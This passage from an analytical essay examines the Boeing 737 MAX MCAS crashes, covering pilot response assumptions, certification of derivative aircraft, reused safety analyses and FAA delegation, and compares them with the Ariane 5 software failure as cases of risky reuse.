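| 11 min 3 s | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |

The first officer told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain answered that it was OK. During these four activations, MCAS trimmed nose-down for a total of 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for only 10. The repeated activations were far worse than a single one because the first officer did not re-trim fully between them. The stabilizer moved about 5 degrees, twice the limit of a single activation. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute and crashed into the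 sea.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 the error was much larger. Shortly after lift-off, the left AOA reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The NTSB concluded that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) left the evidence for this out of its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022), US authorities also thought the EAIB gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

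The Ethiopian Airlines crew could have known about MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false AOA reading. Pilots were to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The NTSB says that Boeing had given information about MCAS to every 737 MAX operator four months before the Ethiopian crash.

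The captain, who was flying, faced an active stick shaker, airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed, and a general warning called Master Caution. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. The NTSB reports that he began to trim back about 3 seconds after MCAS stopped, or 12 seconds after it started, but corrected only part of the movement. MCAS trimmed the nose down again 5 seconds after he finished. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from what remained of the first.

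The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and set them to cutout. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim, so the stabilizer stayed where it was and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. In that state, a crew can move the stabilizer only by turning the trim wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warns that this takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. Members of the review team recommended that the procedure adequately emphasize re-trimming electrically before using the cutout switches.

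About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric nose-up inputs, which suggests the crew had reconnected the motor. MCAS trimmed the nose down again 5 seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The House Committee counts four activations, while the NTSB describes three movements of the stabilizer. The additional activation may have been a command that had no effect because the motor was disconnected.

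### Three crews, three responses

| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOA error | About 20 degrees | About 21 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| Main alerts | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus Master Caution |
| MCAS inputs | Several | More than 20 | Three movements |
| Electric re-trimming | Repeated | Repeated, then too little | Incomplete |
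| Cutout switches | Set after several activations | Not used | Set while out of trim, apparently reset later |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed, 189 dead | Crashed, 157 dead |

Neither accident crew responded as Boeing had assumed. On Lion Air 610, the captain re-trimmed quickly for more than five minutes but did not identify a runaway stabilizer. On Ethiopian 302, the crew used the cutout switches early, before they had finished re-trimming. The crew that landed re-trimmed and used the cutout switches.

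The alerts help explain why this was hard. Pilots are supposed to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, which MCAS was already doing. For an airspeed alert, they follow a checklist that does not deal with the stabilizer. Sumwalt (2019), the chairman of the NTSB, told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing’s 737 MAX* that the pilots had been uncertain how to prioritize the alerts.

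### Research on pilots' response times

The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies that supported the FAA's figures of 1 second for pilot recognition and 3 seconds for reaction, and found none. The 3-second figure dates back decades, and the team cites a 1968 FAA circular from a time when crews constantly watched the autopilot. Pilots watch modern, more reliable systems less closely. Yet manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second, so nobody had to show that 1 second was long enough.

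The studies that the team did find point to longer response times. In FAA research published in 1997, 2002 and 2005, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. These pilots are not airline crews, so the figures do not apply directly to the 737 MAX. A 2013 NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams is more relevant because it tested active airline pilots. They also took substantially longer than the FAA guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

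Surprise probably adds to the delay, because airline pilots on an ordinary flight don't expect a failure, whereas test pilots know which one is coming and what to do about it. The accident flights fit this pattern. Both crews took more than 10 seconds to begin trimming against the first activation, but the Lion Air crew averaged about 4 seconds once they knew that more would follow.

Several alerts at once make the task harder. Research cited by the NTSB found that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow attention, so that responses come late or in the wrong order. An FAA team had warned in 1996 that the variety of alerts after a major failure could make the failure itself hard to identify. The NTSB also compares the MAX crashes with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, in the Atlantic. Blocked airspeed probes on that flight set off a succession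 of messages, which French investigators found did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

### How reliable would pilots have to be?

A 4-second figure describes a typical pilot, but an airliner must also be safe with slower ones. Under the conventional limits, the major grade allows false activations at most once in 100,000 flight hours. If they happened that often, and every crew that failed to respond properly lost the aircraft, then keeping such losses below 1 in a billion flight hours would mean that roughly 1 crew in 10,000 could fail at most.

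Simulator tests could not have shown that crews' failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. Even if every crew succeeded, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 independent tests to be 95% confident of that. One of the two pilots in the 2012 email had already taken more than 10 seconds to respond. The NTSB points out that a 2002 FAA and industry study had found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular system design.

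If Boeing had graded false activation in normal flight as hazardous, without the credit for pilot response, it would have had to limit false activations to one in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft could then have met the catastrophic limit even if 1 crew in 100 failed to respond, and about 300 successful tests would have been enough to show that crews were that reliable. With the two independent sensors in the earlier example, false activations would happen only once in 10 billion hours. The aircraft would then meet the catastrophic limit even if no pilot responded, unless a common cause made both sensors give false readings.

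## Why did certification not catch the outdated MCAS assumptions?

Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, almost a year before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. In that time Boeing did not update the system safety assessment for MCAS, and the FAA engineer who reviewed the assessment did not know MCAS had become more powerful. Boeing and the FAA followed a process that concentrates on the parts of an aircraft the manufacturer has changed.

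### Certifying a derivative aircraft

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Boeing received one for the 737 in 1967 and applied to amend it for each later model, including the MAX, instead of seeking a new one. Other manufacturers also amend existing certificates. Airbus had done so 43 times for its A320 family, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). After the crashes, the US transportation secretary set up this committee of five safety experts to review the FAA's aircraft certification process.

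The FAA's Changed Product Rule governs such amendments. The manufacturer has to show that the changed parts of the aircraft, and any areas the changes affect, meet the safety regulations. It does not have to reassess the rest. Normally the newest version of each regulation applies, but the manufacturer may use an older one if the change is not significant, or if meeting the newest version would add little to safety or be impractical.

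Boeing listed 12 significant changes for the MAX. Most were physical, such as the new engines, the winglets and the stronger landing gear. MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions".

FAA guidance also describes changes extensive enough to require a new type certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this guidance deals mainly with large structural changes and does not consider changes in software or in the crew's role. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative.

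### An unchanged sensor with a new use

Boeing did not have to reassess the system that senses angle of attack (AOA) because it was the same as on the older 737 NG and none of the MAX's changes affected it. But MCAS now moved the tail in response to that system's readings.

The rule covers only the effects of a changed part on other parts. MCAS used data from the AOA sensor but did not affect it, so the sensor was not an affected area.

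The same thing could happen with a car's parking sensor. A false reading once a month is a nuisance if the sensor only sounds a beep. But if the manufacturer adds a function that brakes hard whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, the same false reading could cause a crash on a motorway. The sensor is unchanged and fails no more often than before, so in contract terms its guarantee is the same, but a new component relies on it for something more dangerous.

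Members of the review team recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change". Engineers following this recommendation would have listed the five inputs to MCAS, including angle of attack, the input that failed, and asked what MCAS would do if each were wrong.

A broad reading of the existing rule might have led to the same question. Although MCAS did not affect the sensor, it affected what happened to the aircraft when the sensor failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the rule was meant to work from the top down, presuming the whole aircraft was affected unless the manufacturer showed otherwise. Boeing's submissions worked from the bottom up and dealt with each change separately. FAA guidance did not clearly define "affect", and FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule.

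In nearly all of the Special Committee's interviews, people from across the industry and the FAA said that a new type certificate would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny or made the aircraft safer. Many of them worked within the system they were judging, but they are probably right about the sensor, because a full review of the AOA system on its own would have shown that the sensor had a long service record. Their answer is less convincing for cockpit alerts. Boeing used the Changed Product Rule to avoid parts of the newer alerting regulation, and with a new certificate it would have needed some other exemption.

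### Three revisions and one safety assessment

Boeing included the requirements for MCAS in those for the speed trim system, the older function that MCAS extended. These requirements contained a lookup table that sets how far MCAS moves the stabilizer in different flight conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced three versions of the requirements.

| Version | Speeds in the lookup table | Documented safety analysis that the team found |
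|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High only | Yes |
| Revision D | Low speeds added during flight tests | None |
| Revision E (as certified) | High and low | None |

The system safety assessment therefore described a version of MCAS that never entered service. Boeing also left some certification plans unchanged, so they did not mention that MCAS now worked at low speed or that the aircraft relied on it to meet the stall rules.

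Boeing did not update the assessment because it had determined that high speed was the critical case, so it considered an assessment at high speed sufficient for low speed too. Engineers often reason this way. For example, a bridge that can carry a 40-tonne lorry does not need to be tested with a 10-tonne one. Physics also gives Boeing's argument some support, since a given stabilizer movement produces more force at higher speed.

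But the lighter lorry differs from the heavier one only in weight, while the low-speed version of MCAS could move the stabilizer further and no longer needed a high g-force to activate. With the invented figures used earlier, removing the g-force condition made false activations 10,000 times as frequent, which would matter even if each one were milder.

A worst case can stand in for the others only if it is the worst in every way that matters, including how often it happens and how long it lasts. High speed may have been the worst case for the force from a single, brief movement, but not necessarily for repeated movements, which Boeing had set aside by assuming that pilots would re-trim fully after each one.

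The evidence on whether Boeing reassessed MCAS in 2016 is not entirely consistent. The review team saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. But *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, The Columbian's account of a June 2020 timeline by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, describes a revised hazard assessment from 2016. In that revision, Boeing repeated its warning about pilots who take more than 10 seconds to react, but it did not submit the revision to the FAA.

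Both accounts may be right if Boeing revisited the hazard grades in internal papers but did not update the formal safety assessment. In that case, Boeing knew that the 4-second assumption was critical to the new version, but the FAA did not receive the document that recorded this. The review team did not have access to everything, and it describes the hazard and safety assessments as "not consistently updated".

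### A worst case that could not get worse

Boeing used a similar argument for the AOA sensors. In its single and multiple failure analysis, Boeing examined how failures in one system could spread through the aircraft. For angle of attack, engineers considered one combination of failures, in which the aircraft loses the reading on one side and receives a false reading on the other. They had already graded this combination catastrophic, the highest grade, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

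The combination was acceptable only if it occurred no more than once in a billion hours. At the invented rate used earlier, each sensor gives one false reading in 100,000 hours. If each sensor also stops working that often, independently of the other, the combination meets the limit, occurring about once in 5 billion hours because either sensor can be the one that stops working.

A single false reading to MCAS could lead to the loss of the aircraft if the crew did not respond properly. If MCAS uses one sensor at a time, such a reading occurs once in 100,000 hours, 50,000 times as often as the double failure. The analysis covered the most severe outcome but missed a much more frequent way of reaching it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that analyzing the worst case was not adequate for identifying the effects of a single angle-of-attack (AOA) failure.

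The Columbian describes what seems to be the same analysis. In its account, Boeing graded the failure of an AOA sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was extremely remote. "Extremely remote" fits the review team's description better, because that description involves two failures at once.

The FAA never saw this analysis either. Boeing treated it as an internal document, and the FAA did not require it. During its review of the MAX, the European aviation regulator had recommended that Boeing supply it.

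### Where Boeing kept its assumptions

Boeing managed many of its requirements in DOORS, a database that engineers use to link each requirement to related ones and to the tests that verify it. Boeing recorded its assumptions in separate internal documents called coordination sheets. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that people working on the system's requirements could not directly see these assumptions, and that there was no obvious way to check that they stayed valid as the design changed.

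If the database had linked the requirement "move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees" to the assumption "the pilot responds within 4 seconds", an engineer who changed 0.6 to 2.5 would have seen the link and had a reason to ask whether 4 seconds was still soon enough. With the assumption in a separate document, the engineer could change the number without seeing it. Even with a link, Boeing might have replied that high speed was the critical case, but someone would have had to write that answer next to the new number.

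The FAA saw even less, because Boeing sent it only a summary of the functional hazard assessment. The detailed analysis and important assumptions stayed in the coordination sheets. According to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the inspector general found that the safety assessment Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. The FAA therefore received the grade "major" without the assumptions on which that grade depended.

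The hazard summary also reached the FAA too late to influence the design of MCAS, around the time the agency authorized its own certification flight tests.

### Analyses from the previous 737

The hazard assessments for the speed trim system and the flight-control computer were updated versions of reports on the 737 NG. Boeing also reused parts of the NG's system safety assessment, and the review team thought these parts had not been evaluated enough. Engineers revised existing documents instead of writing new ones, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. No document contained an assessment of MCAS as a complete function, from the sensor to the tail to the pilot.

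Separate analyses made it easy to miss hazards that arose between systems. An engineer updating the speed trim report would look for ways speed trim could fail. The angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor had its own analysis, which predated MCAS. The dangerous sequence began in the sensor and ended with the stabilizer, so it did not clearly belong in either document.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that a manufacturer might spread the safety analysis of a control function over several documents, provided that they were well organised and someone had considered the function as a whole. It had the impression that Boeing used hazard assessments to describe a finished design, when they should have helped to shape it. For MCAS, Boeing relied on pilots first, although its own instructions called for engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or to add protective features or warnings, before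 doing so.

The Special Committee mentions that the system Boeing reconfigured for MCAS had operated safely for 200 million flight hours. That record is good evidence about speed trim on the NG but very weak evidence about MCAS, because in none of those hours could a false AOA reading make the system push the nose down repeatedly while the pilot pulled back. The committee also recommends that the FAA warn manufacturers about transferring "historical assumptions" when they adapt an existing system several times.

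### Was MCAS new?

The FAA gives new features more attention, so it mattered whether MCAS counted as one. Boeing's engineers did not regard it as "new or novel", partly because the military tanker already had a version. This view had some basis for Revision C, whose lookup table covered only high speeds, as the tanker's did. Revision D removed that similarity, and the MAX's version already differed from the tanker's in its sensors and in what happened when the pilot pulled the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that these differences made MCAS novel, and that Boeing should have clearly pointed this out to the FAA's technical staff.

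Pilot training requirements, as well as engineering judgement, influenced how Boeing presented MCAS. According to The Columbian, minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting record a decision to describe MCAS as a modification of an existing system so that the FAA would not require more pilot training. The inspector general cited the meeting as an example of how Boeing presented the system "in order to meet program goals".

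Gates reports that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as one. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the FAA did not review MCAS in detail partly because Boeing had indicated that it would rarely activate. Boeing also did not assess MCAS under the regulation on equipment that pilots use, so MCAS underwent no human-factors tests.

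Rare activation is a poor reason for a light review of MCAS, because it describes how often the system activates when its sensors are right and leaves out activations caused by sensor errors.

### What the FAA delegated, and what it knew

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

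The FAA divided the certification of the MAX into about 90 detailed plans. The Columbian reports that it had delegated 28 of 87 by late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017. The 87% delegated by 2016 included the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The Special Committee gives a slightly different starting point of 35 out of 93 plans, and says that the FAA normally delegates more as it becomes comfortable with a design.

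The FAA became comfortable with MCAS based on an earlier version of its design. The agency kept responsibility for approving the flight-control system for several years, then delegated it to Boeing late in the process. The FAA engineer who recommended the delegation had reviewed the safety assessment but did not know that MCAS could now move the stabilizer much further than in the earlier version.

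The FAA's test pilots did learn about the low-speed version of MCAS in 2016 while flying the aircraft, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to various other FAA staff but played down its significance.

| FAA staff | Role | Knew that MCAS had changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots | Flew the MAX before certification | Yes |
| Engineer reviewing the safety assessment | Recommended delegating approval to Boeing | No |
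| Official responsible for the manual change | Agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | No |

Boeing's procedures made it harder to close this gap. Employees doing FAA work were supposed to try to settle questions inside the Boeing unit first. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand how to show compliance, and they had to write a summary of the conversation afterwards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on these employees.

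The Special Committee considered delegation appropriate and effective, and warned against dismantling it. The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But it also said that delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the FAA stays well informed, so the two views are closer than they seem.

Events after the Lion Air crash suggest that a lack of information was the larger problem. In January 2019, FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail for the first time, and several told the inspector general that they had never before seen a full picture of how it worked. Gates reports that the FAA then concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked or how it interacted with other systems. An FAA engineer who had kept responsibility for the approval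 and read only that assessment would probably have missed the danger too. Keeping that responsibility would have helped mainly by giving the engineer a reason to ask for more information.

The draft was still going through management review when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed. The FAA never finished it.

### Removing MCAS from the manual

Early drafts of the MAX's flight crew operations manual described MCAS. Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time of Revision D, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process for getting all the specialists concerned to agree. The FAA official who accepted the removal thought MCAS still worked as Boeing had first designed it.

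Training was again a large part of the reason. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. The Columbian reports that Southwest Airlines, an important early customer, had asked for this. Describing MCAS in the manual might have led the FAA to require more training.

The FAA had already asked whether the MAX's many differences might together call for more training, even if each was small. Boeing replied that it had never had to consider cumulative effects for earlier derivatives and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016, about two months before Boeing approved the low-speed version of MCAS.

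Boeing could also revise the operations manual without certification engineers seeing the changes. FAA regulations require an approved flight manual that contains all the operating procedures, but separate FAA guidance let Boeing put most of them in the operations manual, which the FAA does not approve.

The decision to leave MCAS out of the manual relied on the same untested assumption as the hazard grade, that a false activation would look like a runaway stabilizer. Boeing and the FAA had both concluded that it would. Pilots already knew the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, so on that assumption they did not need to know which system had caused the movement. But the omission took away information that might have helped them if the assumption was wrong. It also left the FAA board that set training requirements unable to judge whether pilots needed to know about MCAS.

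### Did Boeing and the FAA follow the rules?

The official reviews largely agree about the Changed Product Rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA followed the rule, and that it worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with cumulative effects, connections between systems and human factors. The Special Committee found "good faith compliance efforts" by both. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that both followed the established process, but that limitations in the process led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

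The review team's finding covers only how Boeing and the FAA decided that the MAX was a derivative and which regulations applied to it. The team did not find that the aircraft met all of those regulations, and it asked the FAA to look again at several, including those on stalls and the autopilot. It also found many instances where Boeing's development process fell short of the industry standard Boeing had chosen to follow.

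Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. Insurance Journal reports that, in its response to the inspector general's timeline, Boeing said it was committed to transparency with the FAA and had made "robust improvements" to the flight-control system. The FAA acknowledged poor communication, both with Boeing and internally, and said that certification "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers".

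The FAA can fairly complain that Boeing did not tell the agency's certification engineers about a change that made MCAS much more powerful. But the FAA's own test pilots knew about the change, so the agency could have told its engineers itself.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reaches a harsher conclusion, calling the FAA's review "grossly insufficient" and arguing that if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system itself must be flawed. The AOA sensor supports this argument, because Boeing could leave it out of the review without breaking the rule. Revision D involved a different kind of failure, because FAA engineers could not have assessed the low-speed version of MCAS without knowing that it existed, even under a rule that covered everything affecting a change.

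## How much of each failure was due to reuse?

Reuse is one of several possible causes of the Ariane 5 and MAX failures. The House Committee blames the regulatory system for the MAX crashes, while other investigators give more weight to maintenance, the pilots or the reliance on a single sensor. Engineers have disagreed just as much about what destroyed Ariane 5.

To judge how much a cause mattered, we can ask whether the loss would still have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same. This is a better test than giving each cause a percentage, because several causes may each be necessary. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark, so it makes no sense to call the spark a third of the cause.

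Accident investigators often use a weaker version of this test. Indonesia's KNKT listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air flight 610. It counts something as a contributing factor if the accident would have been less likely or less severe without it, according to the definition quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Karmini and Mason, in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, quote an investigator as saying, "If one of the nine hadn't occurred, maybe the accident wouldn't have happened."

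### Rival explanations for Ariane 5

*Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?* (Nuseibeh, 1997) collects five explanations of the failure, each placing the fault in a different part of engineering. Programmers pointed to the unprotected conversion, and designers to the rule that shut down a working processor. Requirements engineers pointed to code that no longer met any requirement, test engineers to the missing trajectory test, and project managers to weak reviews. Nuseibeh also reports a colleague's observation that all these claims came from researchers, and that practitioners were much less keen to accept the blame.

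Nuseibeh considers all five valid and adds a sixth, poor risk management. The SRI's engineers had left some variables unprotected to limit the processor's load, and nobody reconsidered that decision when the rocket changed. Nuseibeh prefers this explanation to that of Jézéquel and Meyer, who blame the reuse of a component without a precise specification. In practice the two explanations are close, because both imply that someone should have rechecked an old decision in its new setting. With a written specification, that person would have known what to check.

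In his 1998 note, Peter Ladkin objects to treating reuse as a type of error. Jézéquel and Meyer had ruled out errors of design, implementation and testing, and concluded that the failure was due to a reuse error. Ladkin replies that if the hardware worked, either the design or the requirements must have been wrong, and he thinks it was the requirements. His point about classification is fair, but it doesn't explain how the requirements came to be wrong. Alignment continued after lift-off on Ariane 5 because engineers had wanted that on Ariane 4.

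### Le Lann's systems engineering argument

In his 1996 paper, Le Lann attributes the loss to ten faults: three in the requirements, five in the design of the on-board computing system and two in its sizing. He considers none of them software errors. He argues that the flight would have failed in the same way even if engineers had proved that every module met its specification.

Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, later reduces the ten to one: nobody specified that alignment should stop at lift-off. Only someone who knew Ariane 5's technology could have known that it should. On this account, reuse is irrelevant, because the mistake would have been the same whether the alignment function was reused or new, and whether it was hardware or software.

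Ladkin's research group calls Le Lann's argument "compelling" in the University of Bielefeld's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, and says that the group's causal graph of the accident supports it. A causal graph links each event to the factors without which it would not have happened.

Le Lann is right that a newly written alignment program could have overflowed too. But he calls the missing instruction the only cause because no other cause comes before it in the graph. That conclusion is doubtful. Engineers left BH unprotected to save processing time, which had nothing to do with whether Ariane 5 needed alignment in flight, so the graph has at least two starting points.

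Le Lann also doesn't explain why the alignment function was running. A team that started from Ariane 5's own launch sequence would have had no reason to keep it on after lift-off. He comes close to conceding this when he describes Flight 501 as the only flight of "Ariane 4.5", an imaginary launcher that combined Ariane 5's technology with a need for alignment after lift-off.

Le Lann adds that flights 502 and 503, which he counts as successful, flew with alignment switched off after lift-off. This fits his account, but ESA's list of corrections also included keeping the processor running after a fault, so the two flights cannot show which correction mattered.

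### Was the shutdown rule enough by itself?

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that the overflow "in itself did not cause the mission to fail" and that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The shutdown rule alone, however, would not have destroyed the rocket. The Ariane 4 SRI was nearly the same unit and presumably had the same rule, but BH never overflowed on Ariane 4.

Leaving the conversion of BH unprotected was safe on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The rule was wrong on both rockets, because it assumed that an exception meant broken hardware, and software on either rocket could contain a design error. Reuse carried this flaw into Ariane 5, where the new trajectory exposed it.

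The table removes one cause at a time.

| Cause removed | Would the rocket have survived? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment after lift-off | Almost certainly | The conversion that overflowed was part of alignment |
| Unprotected conversion of BH | Almost certainly | Nothing in flight needed an accurate BH |
| Shutdown at any exception | Probably | The gyros and accelerometers were working, though the SRI would also have had to contain the error |
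| Identical software in both SRIs | Perhaps | A second design could have had the same limit |
| Lack of a test on the Ariane 5 trajectory | Very probably | The Board says such a test would have exposed the failure, though engineers would still have had to correct it |
| Reuse of the SRI software | Probably | A new design would have had no reason to align in flight, but might have had other faults |

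The alignment function, the unprotected conversion and probably the shutdown rule all came to Ariane 5 in the reused SRI, and removing any one of them would probably have saved the rocket. Reuse therefore explains how the technical faults got there, but it explains less about why nobody found them. It did play some part in that, because people believed earlier use had qualified the SRI, so a full test seemed less necessary.

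### Reused code and reused analysis

The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that MCAS relied on data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier configuration. This describes the safety case better than the software, because the version of MCAS on the aircraft that crashed had new activation conditions and could move the stabilizer about four times as far as the first version for the MAX. Boeing reused the AOA sensors, the trim motor and the cutout switches. It also reused its assumptions about pilots, parts of the 737 NG's safety assessments, and the hazard grades from the high-speed version of MCAS.

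Reusing code puts an old component into new conditions, whereas reusing an analysis applies an old safety argument to a component or situation it may no longer fit. In the braking example, replacing the controller but keeping the old one's 40 m certificate would be reusing an analysis.

The two kinds of reuse make different changes hard to notice. An engineer who compared the SRI software on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have found almost no difference, although the rocket had changed. On the 737 MAX, MCAS itself changed, but its safety assessment was almost the same before and after March 2016, so comparing the two versions would have shown little sign of the change.

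They also need different tests. Running the old SRI software on the new trajectory would have revealed the fault. On the accident flights, MCAS did what its requirements specified, so testing it against them would not have revealed the problem. Boeing needed to test the argument's premise that pilots facing all the effects of a false AOA reading would respond correctly.

The early version of MCAS for the MAX had a g-force condition, so a faulty sensor would almost certainly not have activated it in the ordinary climbs of the two accident flights. If Boeing had kept that version, both aircraft would probably have survived, although the MAX might not have met the handling rules at low speed. The danger came from the redesign, and reusing the old analysis made it harder to see.

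However, a new analysis might not have changed the outcome if it had again assumed that pilots would respond promptly. Boeing kept the same hazard grades after pilots tried the low-speed version in a simulator. The assumption about pilots was already weak before Boeing applied it to MCAS, whereas the assumption about BH had been true on the older Ariane rocket.

### The single sensor and the pressure on training

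KNKT named the reliance on a single AOA sensor among its nine factors. Removing that factor gives the clearest result for either aircraft. On both accident flights the two sensors differed by about 20 degrees or more, so a comparison between them could have kept MCAS off. With MCAS off, the pilots would still have had the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed readings, but the aircraft would not have kept trimming its nose down.

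The use of a single sensor was partly connected to reuse, because the hazard grade that made one sensor acceptable depended on the inherited assumptions about pilots.

Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training was an earlier cause. It gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS and also encouraged reuse, since pilots need less training for an aircraft that resembles the previous model. Without that wish, pilots might have practised handling a false activation, but MCAS could still have relied on one sensor.

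Nobody knows how much simulator practice would have helped. After the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines sent out information about MCAS through the electronic system Logipad. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, points out in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* that sending it this way did not let the airline make sure pilots had read and understood it. The crash therefore shows the limits of a written notice, but we can learn little from it about how a crew trained in a simulator would have done.

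### Maintenance on the Lion Air aircraft

Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, miscalibrated the sensor that later gave MCAS false readings on the Lion Air aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The FAA revoked the company's repair station certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out. Mechanics should also have checked the sensor after installing it. The captain of the 28 October flight reported the alerts, which gave another chance to find the fault, but the aircraft took off the next morning with much the same sensor error.

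A correctly calibrated sensor would almost certainly have prevented the Lion Air crash, but not the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, where the angle-of-attack reading was normal until shortly after lift-off.

Investigators disagree about what happened to the Ethiopian sensor. Witnesses told Ethiopia's EAIB that nobody had found bird remains near the runway. According to *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings*, the EAIB found no evidence of damage in flight, while the NTSB replied that searchers had never recovered the sensor. The BEA reports that the sensor's manufacturer used wind-tunnel tests and modelling to examine how the vane could have failed, and concluded that only an impact, most likely with a bird, could explain the data. That is better evidence than the absence of bird remains, and it makes a maintenance error an unlikely cause of the second crash.

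### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

KNKT spread responsibility for the Lion Air crash across design, training and maintenance. For the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the EAIB gave repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the single probable cause. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the NTSB rejected the view that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable, and wanted the crew's management of the emergency added as a cause. The BEA agrees with the EAIB about MCAS but objects that the EAIB did not properly analyse the crew's actions, especially those before MCAS first activated.

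The BEA's case begins with the crew's response to the stick shaker. The procedure for that warning is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, and gently lower the nose. Of these steps, the crew only lowered the nose. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, first at about 350 feet, although the airline's policy was to wait until 500 feet. On the third attempt it stayed engaged for 33 seconds. But the false AOA reading had corrupted the autopilot's minimum speed, so it put the aircraft into a descent to reach a speed above the 340-knot limit.

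The crew did not disengage the autothrottle, which left the engines at take-off thrust because of the sensor failure. The crew had selected a speed of 238 knots, but the aircraft later flew at 360 to 375 knots. At 375 knots, the force from a given stabilizer angle would be about 2.5 times as large as at 238. This supports the BEA's view that excess thrust made the aircraft much harder to control.

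The BEA also thinks the captain used too little electric trim. After the first MCAS activation, he pulled on the column with 100 to 125 pounds (45 to 57 kg) of force but trimmed nose-up for only 2 seconds. Crews who flew the scenario in Boeing's simulator found it instinctive to trim as much as they needed. That comparison is a little unfair, since pilots taking part in an accident investigation have some idea of what is coming.

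The EAIB's cockpit transcript contains evidence for both sides. The captain asked what was going on 19 seconds after the stick shaker started, and got no answer. But the first officer, who had only about 300 hours of flying experience, suggested using the cutout switches 13 seconds after the second MCAS activation began. About a minute later, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it wasn't working.

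The BEA says that by then nobody could manage the forces on the column and the trim wheel. AirInsight reports that the EAIB also considered the control forces unmanageable. The two agencies disagree about why the forces became so large. The EAIB blames MCAS, while the BEA also cites the thrust and the insufficient trimming. These explanations are compatible, because the force depends on both the stabilizer's position and the airspeed.

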